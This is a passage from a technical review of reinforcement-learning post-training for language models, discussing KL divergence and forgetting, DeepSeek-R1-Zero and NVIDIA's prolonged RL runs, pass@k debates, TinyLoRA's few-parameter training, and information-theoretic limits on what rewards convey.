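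In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report even less consistent results. They trained models on documents containing new facts, without any RL, and compared KL divergence per token on those documents with declines in instruction following and mathematics. For news-style documents, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. But none of the eight correlations was statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a value beyond about ±0.81 because each comes from only six training methods.

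The studies also measured different things under the same name.

| Study | Direction of the divergence | Where it was measured | Relation to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trained model to starting model | Answers to general instructions | Gold reward rises, then falls |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Starting model to trained model | New task | R² of 0.96 in the small network, 0.71 in language models |
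| Chen and colleagues | Starting model to trained model | 100 evaluation examples | Correlation of 0.52 |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Not stated | Training documents, per token | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.54 |

A more direct way to prevent forgetting is to limit changes on old material while leaving the new task unrestricted. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this in supervised training by penalizing the divergence from the starting model to the trained one on samples of older text. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, even when the starting model had generated the samples. The exception was a small model that had trained on so much text that it had little capacity left. It could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English.

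This makes it unlikely that a large change on the new task directly causes forgetting. More plausibly, such a change usually alters behavior on other material too because the same weights control both, as seems to have happened when the Minecraft agent lost its skill with furnaces. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't have an explanation of the mechanism. If shared weights are the cause, how much the other behavior changes would depend on the model's spare capacity, the training method and how closely the tasks are related, so there is little reason to expect one threshold in nats.

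It is also unclear whether RL's advantage lasts through long runs. Chen and colleagues' RL runs lasted only a few hundred optimization steps. In a simplified simulation that used bell curves instead of a language model, they found that RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behavior was far from anything the starting policy did. Heavier RL is more likely to train for such behavior. Periodically replacing the reference model with a recent version also removes the fixed limit on total distance from the starting policy.

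Average benchmark scores can hide some of the losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of post-training and wrongly afterwards, correcting for guessing. Pretrained models trained to reason, by RL or supervised fine-tuning, generally forgot fewer than 10% of questions. The losses were 10–20% for general knowledge and higher for culture, while mathematics and logic improved. Some of the missing answers may still be in the model but harder to elicit.

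### Distance from which model?

Most of these forgetting experiments started from models that had already been post-trained, so their KL figures measure distance from the post-trained model rather than from the pretrained model. That distance can grow even when a model is moving back toward its pretrained behavior.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found signs that further training can undo the gains from post-training. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 27% and the post-trained version scored 50%. After supervised training on news-style documents, the post-trained model's score fell to 24%. Across benchmarks, the skills that had improved most in post-training tended to decline most, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the improvement and the decline are both calculated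 from the post-trained score. Similar scores also don't prove that the model had returned to its pretrained behavior.

Still, a model with a large KL divergence from its starting model could depend more on pretraining, not less. To find out, researchers would also have to measure the trained model's divergence from the pretrained model, on prompts where the reward doesn't favor one answer over another.

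## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL: thousands of training steps

Chen and colleagues found little forgetting in RL runs that lasted a few hundred steps. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and NVIDIA trained a much smaller model for about 3,000 in a project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Both developers repeatedly replaced the reference model, so the KL penalty never kept either model close to its starting point for long. Long runs like these are central to a dispute over whether RL gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

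### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, expected human reasoning patterns to limit what the model would explore. They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. Training used GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. Programs checked the answers against a reference or ran test cases, and nothing scored the reasoning.

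Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the whole run had about 5.3 million rollouts. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the KL coefficient was 0.001. Every 400 steps, about 25 times in all, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, R1-Zero's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of this gain, since the model also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition that postdates its pretraining data.

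R1-Zero's RL run took 101,000 GPU hours, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The RLHF Book reports 2.8 million GPU hours of pretraining, so RL made up about 3.5% of R1-Zero's compute. The 5% calculated earlier for DeepSeek-R1 is higher because it includes 147,000 GPU hours across both models: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The proportions are similar in dollars. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million the company had already spent.

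DeepSeek trained R1 starting from V3 Base rather than from R1-Zero, and used R1-Zero to generate examples of reasoning. It apparently went back to V3 Base again before the last round of fine-tuning, in which case the released R1 went through only 1,700 steps of RL. R1-Zero is therefore the better test of what a long RL run does.

V3 Base's pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions that RL could identify and improve.

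### Two languages in one answer

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because V3 Base had trained mostly on those two languages. The reward favored neither, so training did not keep the model to one. But the model had learned both languages in pretraining, so mixing them was a much smaller departure from its prior than the broken English of Facebook's negotiators.

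When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

To measure how this reward affected performance, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (fine-tuned on R1's answers) with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, and accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

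If mixing languages had no effect on accuracy, suppressing it should leave accuracy unchanged. The small drop in coding performance may mean that mixing helped a little, or that the extra reward competed with the reward for correct answers. It could also be chance. DeepSeek didn't repeat the comparison on R1-Zero, so the effect there is unknown.

R1's conversational tone is poor evidence that human habits survive RL, because DeepSeek deliberately added much of it. Before R1's first RL stage, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, and a language model rewrote more using their examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues caution that the vivid style mainly reflects their engineering.

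### How a moving reference allows unlimited distance

When developers replace the reference model with a more recent version, the limit that the KL penalty sets on distance moves too. As noted earlier, with a right-or-wrong reward the best policy has e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds of success. Suppose training reaches that policy before each replacement. If p₀ is the original success rate and p_m is the rate after m rounds, then

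$$\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = e^{m/\beta}\, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If a behavior starts with a success rate of one in a million and the penalty is strong (β = 1), the rate can never exceed 2.7 in a million with a fixed reference. If the reference is replaced after each round, the rate reaches 55% after 14 rounds. No round ends more than about 0.12 nats from its own reference, and the 14 divergences add up to only 0.3 nats, but the final model is 6.9 nats from the original. The penalty stays small throughout because it measures only the divergence from the current round's reference.

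The example assumes that the model finds the behavior often enough to learn from it, which would be unlikely at one in a million. It also uses a far stronger penalty than either real run. Under the 1/β limit given for Diplomacy, DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 would allow about 1,000 nats without any replacement, and NVIDIA's 0.0001 would allow about 10,000.

According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on prolonged training, even such a weak KL penalty can come to dominate the loss, so that the model changes less and less. This may be partly because small differences in wording add up over answers of several thousand tokens. To counter this, NVIDIA replaced the reference model and reset the optimizer whenever progress stalled or validation scores fell.

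Replacing the reference model also helps preserve accidental changes. If a model drifts into a new habit that doesn't affect its reward, the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference keeps pulling it back toward the old one. Once the reference has the new habit too, the penalty discourages the model from losing it. R1-Zero's mixing of languages may have persisted for this reason, although nobody has compared it with a run that had a fixed reference.

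Some developers dropped the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting distribution. NVIDIA's researchers reply that this often applies to base models, but their model could already reason coherently when RL began and benefited from a small penalty.

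### Base models that overtake at large k

R1-Zero's rise on the AIME measures only how often single attempts succeed, so it doesn't show whether RL added abilities. V3 Base might have solved most of the same problems given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in smaller models with pass@k, comparing them before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. k went up to 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

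The RL-trained models did better at small k, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics without a KL penalty. The table gives results on 821 problems that the model didn't train on.

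| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, but most of the loss in range came later. At 150 steps, the loss also depended on the algorithm. Three of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems.

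Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods don't give models new reasoning abilities. On the AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, a model that had trained for 832 steps solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, but the trained model solved one problem that its starting model didn't.

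A KL penalty did not preserve the model's range of solutions. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should ideally keep equally successful solutions in their original proportions, but the result comes from a single run.

### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model can get credit for answers it reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models may benefit more from luck than RL-trained models do, because their answers are more varied, and a model that keeps repeating a few wrong answers is less likely to guess the right one. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL can concentrate a model's final answers even while its choice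 of individual tokens becomes less predictable.

Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. Among grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model then had valid reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

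Judging validity isn't easy, though. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME solutions as a correct example, but it reaches the right answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancel. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, then uses 805 instead of 905. The solution isn't quite correct, but it is more than a guess, since the method is sound and the model discards two earlier attempts because they led to impossible results.

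Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because base models also overtook RL-trained ones on programming tasks, where passing a set of tests by luck is almost impossible.

### How RL loses correct solutions

A model can lose a correct solution because RL rewards only the solutions it happens to sample. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyze one update to the choice of a single token. Call the total probability of correct tokens Q₊ and that of incorrect tokens Q₋. With N samples and learning rate η, they show that Q₊ changes by

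$$\Delta Q_+ = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S)\,Q_- A + (S - R_w)\,Q_+ B + S\,(Q_+ U_- - Q_- U_+)\Big]$$

R_c and R_w are the rewards for correct and incorrect tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities for the sampled correct and incorrect tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled correct and incorrect tokens.

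The terms with A and B are never negative, since rewarding sampled successes and penalizing sampled failures both help. The last term can be positive or negative. When S is positive, the update pushes down every unsampled token, including the correct ones. If those correct tokens had substantial probability, the update can make success less likely.

More samples shrink this term, because a token with probability p contributes p²(1−p)^N to it on average. A token with a 1% chance is missing from 16 samples 85% of the time, but from 512 samples 0.6% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover whole solutions or long runs, but the same mechanism would explain why a model trained with few rollouts per problem becomes reliable at common solutions but loses rare ones.

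Yue and colleagues found some support for this when they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@128 improved, though the base model still scored higher at large k. The comparison is imperfect because they could run only 220 steps with 32 rollouts, and pass@1 had not yet caught up.

### NVIDIA's longer runs

Contrary to Yue and colleagues, the ProRL team reported gains in pass@k at large k after prolonged training with resets. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs. Its average pass@1 was higher than the starting model's by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

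These differences in tasks and training length may explain part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues followed a run of 450 steps and left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually surpass its base model. They also tested familiar kinds of problems, whereas NVIDIA's largest gain by far was on puzzles. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, suggests that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behavior near the edge of its competence.

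NVIDIA's starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from R1's answers, and Yue and colleagues agree that distillation can add abilities. Even a clear gain over that model therefore wouldn't show that RL had gone beyond pretraining. To separate the effects of distillation and RL, researchers would also have to compare the final model with the pretrained Qwen model.

Some gains may also come from learning to format answers correctly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that formatting accounts for most of the improvement in a short run. Another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate then raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grading was lenient about format, so longer training did improve reasoning. But a related test looked at 29 grade-school problems where a base model's most likely answer was wrong before RL and right afterward.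 The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded, so it could already solve these problems some of the time without RL.

### Problems the starting model never solved

The strongest evidence for new abilities would be success on problems that the starting model cannot solve in any realistic number of attempts. GRPO learns nothing from a problem while every rollout fails, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs some added structure before a model can learn to solve such problems from reward.

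Models do sometimes learn to solve problems that the starting model could not, probably by generalizing from other problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retests problems during RL that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction become solvable within 256 attempts, but the model loses the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, presumably selected before training, raises pass@256 above the starting model's level, while training on easier problems can lower it.

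Selecting problems this way exaggerates the gains. The starting model could probably already solve some of these problems, but so rarely that its first 256 attempts failed, and it could have solved them in the next 256 without any training. Giving the starting model a second set of 256 attempts on the same problems would control for this. A similar correction applies to the problems that the model seems to have lost the ability to solve.

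Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA and helped write *BroRL*, also count more losses than gains across the models they compare. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. RL can make some problems solvable that were previously out of practical reach, but in most of these experiments the model loses the ability to solve more problems than it gains. Best-of-K results for Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model covered later, provide evidence on the same question at a larger scale.

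Neither result shows when pretraining stops mattering. A model that loses rare solutions has moved away from its starting distribution without learning anything new, and its remaining solutions may still be typical of the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned relatively high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems.

### What a step contains

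Step counts are hard to compare across these runs because a step can contain very different amounts of training.

| Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps |
| Yue and colleagues' GRPO run | 450 | 1,024 | None |
| NVIDIA's prolonged training | About 3,000 | 4,096 | 0.0001, reference replaced when needed |

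The NVIDIA row is based on the assumptions that the batch size of 256 refers to problems, with 16 rollouts each, and that the settings in *Scaling Up RL* applied throughout the 3,000 steps that Liu and colleagues report. If so, the small model generated about 12 million rollouts, more than twice as many as R1-Zero, in less than a third of the steps.

The word "step" is ambiguous. NVIDIA updated the weights four times for each batch of rollouts, so 3,000 steps could mean 3,000 or 12,000 updates. *Scaling Up RL* mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", which doesn't match either figure.

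The learning rate can also make a run look finished when more steps would still improve the model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the gain from 2,000 extra steps came after training had apparently plateaued.

How much the model learns from a step also depends on how often rollouts on the same problem get different rewards. With a success rate of 50%, almost every group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures. With a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups do, and the rest contribute nothing to the reward gradient. GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A lone success among 16 rollouts therefore gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each success when half succeed.

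The ProRL model stopped improving at about 3,000 steps and got worse with further training at 16 rollouts per problem. When Liu and colleagues continued from the same checkpoint with 512 rollouts per problem, it began improving again. This shows that the plateau was a limit of that training recipe, not of RL or the starting model.

### Sudden changes during training

None of these studies shows a model abruptly departing from its pretrained behavior. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at about step 8,200, but DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues attribute the jump to that change.

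Guo and colleagues also describe an "aha moment", when an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupted its own solution with "Wait, wait" and started again. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They take this pattern as a sign that the model learned different kinds of reflection at different stages. The longer answer limit may have contributed to the spike, because it took effect at about the same time and gave the model more room to reconsider its solutions.

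Other words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", gradually became five to seven times as common over the run. Some of that rise may be due to longer answers. Pretrained models also reflect sometimes, as the base model did when it abandoned two attempts at the AIME problem.

The sudden changes in NVIDIA's runs look more like training failures than signs that pretraining had stopped anchoring the model. In the third run, answers suddenly grew longer because the model was repeating itself and failing to stop. Penalizing unfinished answers reduced the problem. Elsewhere, coding scores fell sharply and recovered after NVIDIA reset the reference model and the optimizer.

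## Training thirteen parameters: how much information reward supplies

DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero's RL, yet the reward for each rollout was little more than a pass or a fail. Several researchers have argued from this that RL can add only a little to what a model learned in pretraining. The most striking evidence is that training as few as 13 parameters can make a model better at mathematics while its billions of pretrained weights stay fixed. Whether this means pretraining still anchors the model's behavior depends on how much a small amount of information can change that behavior.

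### An update of 26 bytes

Fine-tuning normally adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, freezes the pretrained weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix, built from two much thinner matrices. Even at its smallest setting, it trains about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one. To each weight matrix W, it adds the correction

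$$U\,\Sigma\,\big(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u\big)\,V^\top$$

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. TinyLoRA uses only the top two, so the update can only recombine some of the strongest directions already in the pretrained weights. The matrices P_i are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which every layer can share. With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, the update takes up 26 bytes.

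Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, then tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows the results for three of them and the average of all six.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
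| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87%. These proportions are approximate because the first and last rows come from an earlier study.

A separate experiment compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training 13 parameters with RL raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters raised it to only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

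Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution without marking which tokens matter, so a tiny adapter uses up its capacity on wording. In RL, the features that make an answer correct consistently correlate with higher reward across samples, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the supervised runs used solutions the model hadn't written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if the model trained on its own solutions.

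The size of the gain on GSM8K is also uncertain. The same untrained model scores 76% in one experiment and 88.2% in the other, so training the 13 parameters added either 15 points or fewer than 4. If the lower baseline reflects a stricter answer format or a different prompt, some of the 15 points may come from learning to present answers properly. The larger gains on MATH500 suggest that better presentation doesn't explain all of the improvement.

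Memorizing the training answers can't explain the results, because thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to store the answers to thousands of problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses RL updates with TinyLoRA and uses their small size to prove guarantees about performance on problems outside the training set.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Differences between models fit this idea. Larger models need fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. Qwen models need about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved.

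In a follow-up study, *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) showed that finding good values for these parameters takes little feedback. They trained TinyLoRA adapters on ten models from four families without using gradients. Their search method tries a setting of the parameters, counts how many problems the model solves and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting. With up to four parameters, it matched or beat GRPO. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it overtook GRPO's final accuracy after 2,000 attempted solutions on average, whereas GRPO used 101,000. Those 2,000 pass-or-fail results contain at most 250 bytes of information. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because accuracy was measured on the model's single most likely answer, which the search optimized directly, while GRPO had to optimize the accuracy of random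 samples.

### An upper limit on reward information

The amount that a policy gradient can learn from reward has a strict upper limit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives it by writing the gradient from one rollout as G = S × A. S is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, and A is the advantage, meaning the reward minus the average for that problem. The model writes the rollout before anything scores it, so S contains no new information about which answers the scorer accepts. All of that information has to come through A:

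$$I(G; F \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

Here F is the rule that assigns rewards. I is mutual information, the number of bits the gradient reveals about that rule beyond what earlier training revealed, and H is entropy, the average information in an outcome. In Morris and colleagues' version of this limit, k rollouts on one prompt convey at most k × H(R) bits, where R is the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward, that is at most k bits.

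A hypothetical run of 10,000 steps with 512 pass-or-fail rollouts per step has 5.12 million rollouts, so its rewards convey at most 5.12 million bits, or 640 kilobytes. Reaching that limit would require a success rate of 50% throughout. If only 1 in 100 rollouts succeeds, the limit falls to about 0.08 bits per rollout, or 52 kilobytes for the whole run.

Even an average success rate of 50% doesn't guarantee much information. If a model always solves half of its problems and always fails the other half, it learns nothing from them under GRPO.

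R1-Zero's run was about the size of the invented run. Thinking Machines estimates that the run's rewards supplied 5.3 million bits, one per rollout, though DeepSeek's extra reward for formatting could have added a little. A LoRA adapter can store that much, so Thinking Machines predicts that one could reproduce R1-Zero's results. It tested the idea at a smaller scale by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, learned as well as full fine-tuning. Adapters also matched full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems.

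### Why changed weights don't measure information

The number of weights that RL changes is another possible, though perhaps misleading, measure of how much a model has learned. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the difference mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write, and found that KL penalties had little effect on how many weights changed.

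Reinforcement learning left 86% of R1-Zero's weights unchanged. The other 14% of its 671 billion weights is about 94 billion, or roughly 18,000 changed weights for every bit of reward. One bit can change so many weights because it multiplies a gradient that covers the whole network. The size and direction of each change also depend on which rollouts the model sampled, so much of the change may be noise.

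Rounding also explains some of the unchanged weights. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in an RL run to make the changes big enough to register, and most of the apparent sparsity vanished. Using a more careful test for changed weights, they found that between 36% and 92% of the weights in newer models were unchanged after RL.

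The two models from NVIDIA's prolonged runs are at the low end of that range, with 38% and 36% of their weights unchanged. Three other models trained by RL from the same starting model kept 46% to 54% unchanged. Longer training may explain the difference, though the runs also used different data and algorithms. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise finds that more weights change as RL continues, while accuracy goes up and down.

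The location of the changes is no better a measure. Zhu and colleagues find that when RL can change any weight, it mostly avoids each matrix's strongest directions, yet TinyLoRA works only with those directions and still gets most of the gain. Very different weight changes can evidently produce similar improvements in mathematics.

### The argument for a 99.9% compute share

If RL provides so little information, it might need nearly all of a model's training compute to shape the model as much as pretraining does. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person suggested that frontier models are now better thought of as RL models that started out as text predictors. Another commenter objected by counting the events that each kind of training can learn from. In pretraining, every predicted token is such an event. In RL, the commenter guessed, a model typically generates about 1,000 tokens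 before it gets a reward. If a share s of the compute goes to RL and a reward takes n tokens, the two stages provide equal numbers of events when

$$\frac{s}{n} = 1 - s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With n = 1,000, RL would need 99.9% of the compute. The commenter called this a naive count and expected it to be too high.

Counting bits gives an even higher share. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model gains up to about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A long reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens to produce at most one bit, and a long agent task takes perhaps a million. If every token takes the same compute, RL would need about 99.997% of total compute to supply as much information as pretraining with the reasoning problems, and about 99.99997% with the agent tasks. Generating text usually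 takes more compute than reading it, which would raise these shares further.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *bits per sample* that RL also gets less information when success is rare, whereas supervised training gets more. In his example of a one-token answer that the model gets right with probability p, seeing the right answer provides −log₂ p bits, while a pass or fail result provides at most the entropy of the outcome.

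| Success rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

RL therefore depends on pretraining to make success fairly common first. Patel thinks this is why RL so often seems only to bring out abilities a model already had.

RL made up about 3.5% of R1-Zero's training compute. Even for a model that used more compute after pretraining than during it, such as Cursor's Composer, RL's share could be well below 99.9%. On this argument, pretraining would dominate both models.

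Ord also sees signs of RL's inefficiency in how slowly performance improves. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published charts that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute per answer. The online version, *how well does rl scale*, says this fits with how little information RL receives.

The connection is weaker than it looks. If RL were less efficient by a constant factor, it would need more compute to reach any given score, but each tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as before. The gains would shrink only if information per unit of compute fell during training, which could happen as answers grow longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also notes that Ord's estimate is based on a few points from charts with unnumbered compute axes, and that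 a better algorithm can more than double the rate of improvement.

### What the count leaves out

R1-Zero shows that bits are a poor measure of influence. Ord's rough figures for GPT-4, 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, come to 30 trillion bits of pretraining, nearly six million times what R1-Zero's rewards could convey. Yet R1-Zero's success rate on the AIME rose about fivefold during RL, when the model should barely have changed if influence were proportional to bits.

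A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit, even though, as one commenter on LessWrong pointed out, RL's gradient reaches every token in a rollout. That bit can change the probabilities of thousands of tokens at once, but the upper limit on information already accounts for this because the token gradients are part of S.

The same commenter suggested that the gap might be smaller for usable information than for Shannon information, the kind used in the limits above. An encrypted file, for example, contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use any of it. Researchers call the usable part V-information, where V stands for the kinds of prediction the learner can make. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) describes the idea as starting from the premise that delivered information need not be usable.

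Usable information can also grow through computation. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work out those moves just by reading the rules. AlphaGo Zero's self-play made some of this information usable, although the game results provided at most 3.6 megabytes. RL could likewise derive consequences of information already in a language model, and counting reward bits would not measure how much usable information this had produced.

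Bits also differ in how useful they are for a given task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the information in pretraining has little to do with any particular task, so it acts as noise for that task, while every bit of reward concerns success. Ord and Patel both concede something similar. The 2026 essay gives no data for its claim that RL can therefore produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, but the results of Kulkarni and colleagues make it plausible, since 2,000 rollouts would fill only about four steps of the invented run.

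The most serious problem with the count is that a few bits can select a very different behavior that the model already contains. Shenfeld and colleagues' result implies that making a one-in-a-million behavior universal takes a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one item in a million. The divergence depends only on how rare the behavior was, so a better way of checking sums and an entirely different personality take the same number of bits if they were equally rare.

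RL can't use such efficient questions, however. When a behavior appears once in a million attempts, each attempt provides only about 0.00002 bits, so getting the 20 bits needed to select it takes nearly a million attempts. If the behavior starts at a rate of 1%, selecting it takes only 6.6 bits, which about 80 attempts could provide in principle. Selection therefore takes far fewer attempts when pretraining has already made a behavior fairly common.

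### Strong anchoring or cheap selection?

The small amount of information in rewards is fairly good evidence that a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining. Rewards carrying 640 kilobytes of information could not teach a model a language from scratch along with the history and science written in it, so a trained model that knows these things almost certainly learned them from text. The origin of a model's skills is less clear, because a model can develop skills through computation, as AlphaGo Zero did.

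The upper limit on the information reward supplies is much weaker evidence about how the model will behave. It applies to what a model learns about the reward, and a model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. Facebook's negotiating agents lost their ordinary English in runs whose rewards probably carried less than 2 kilobytes of information. The agents weren't rewarded for staying close to English, so even random changes in wording could accumulate.

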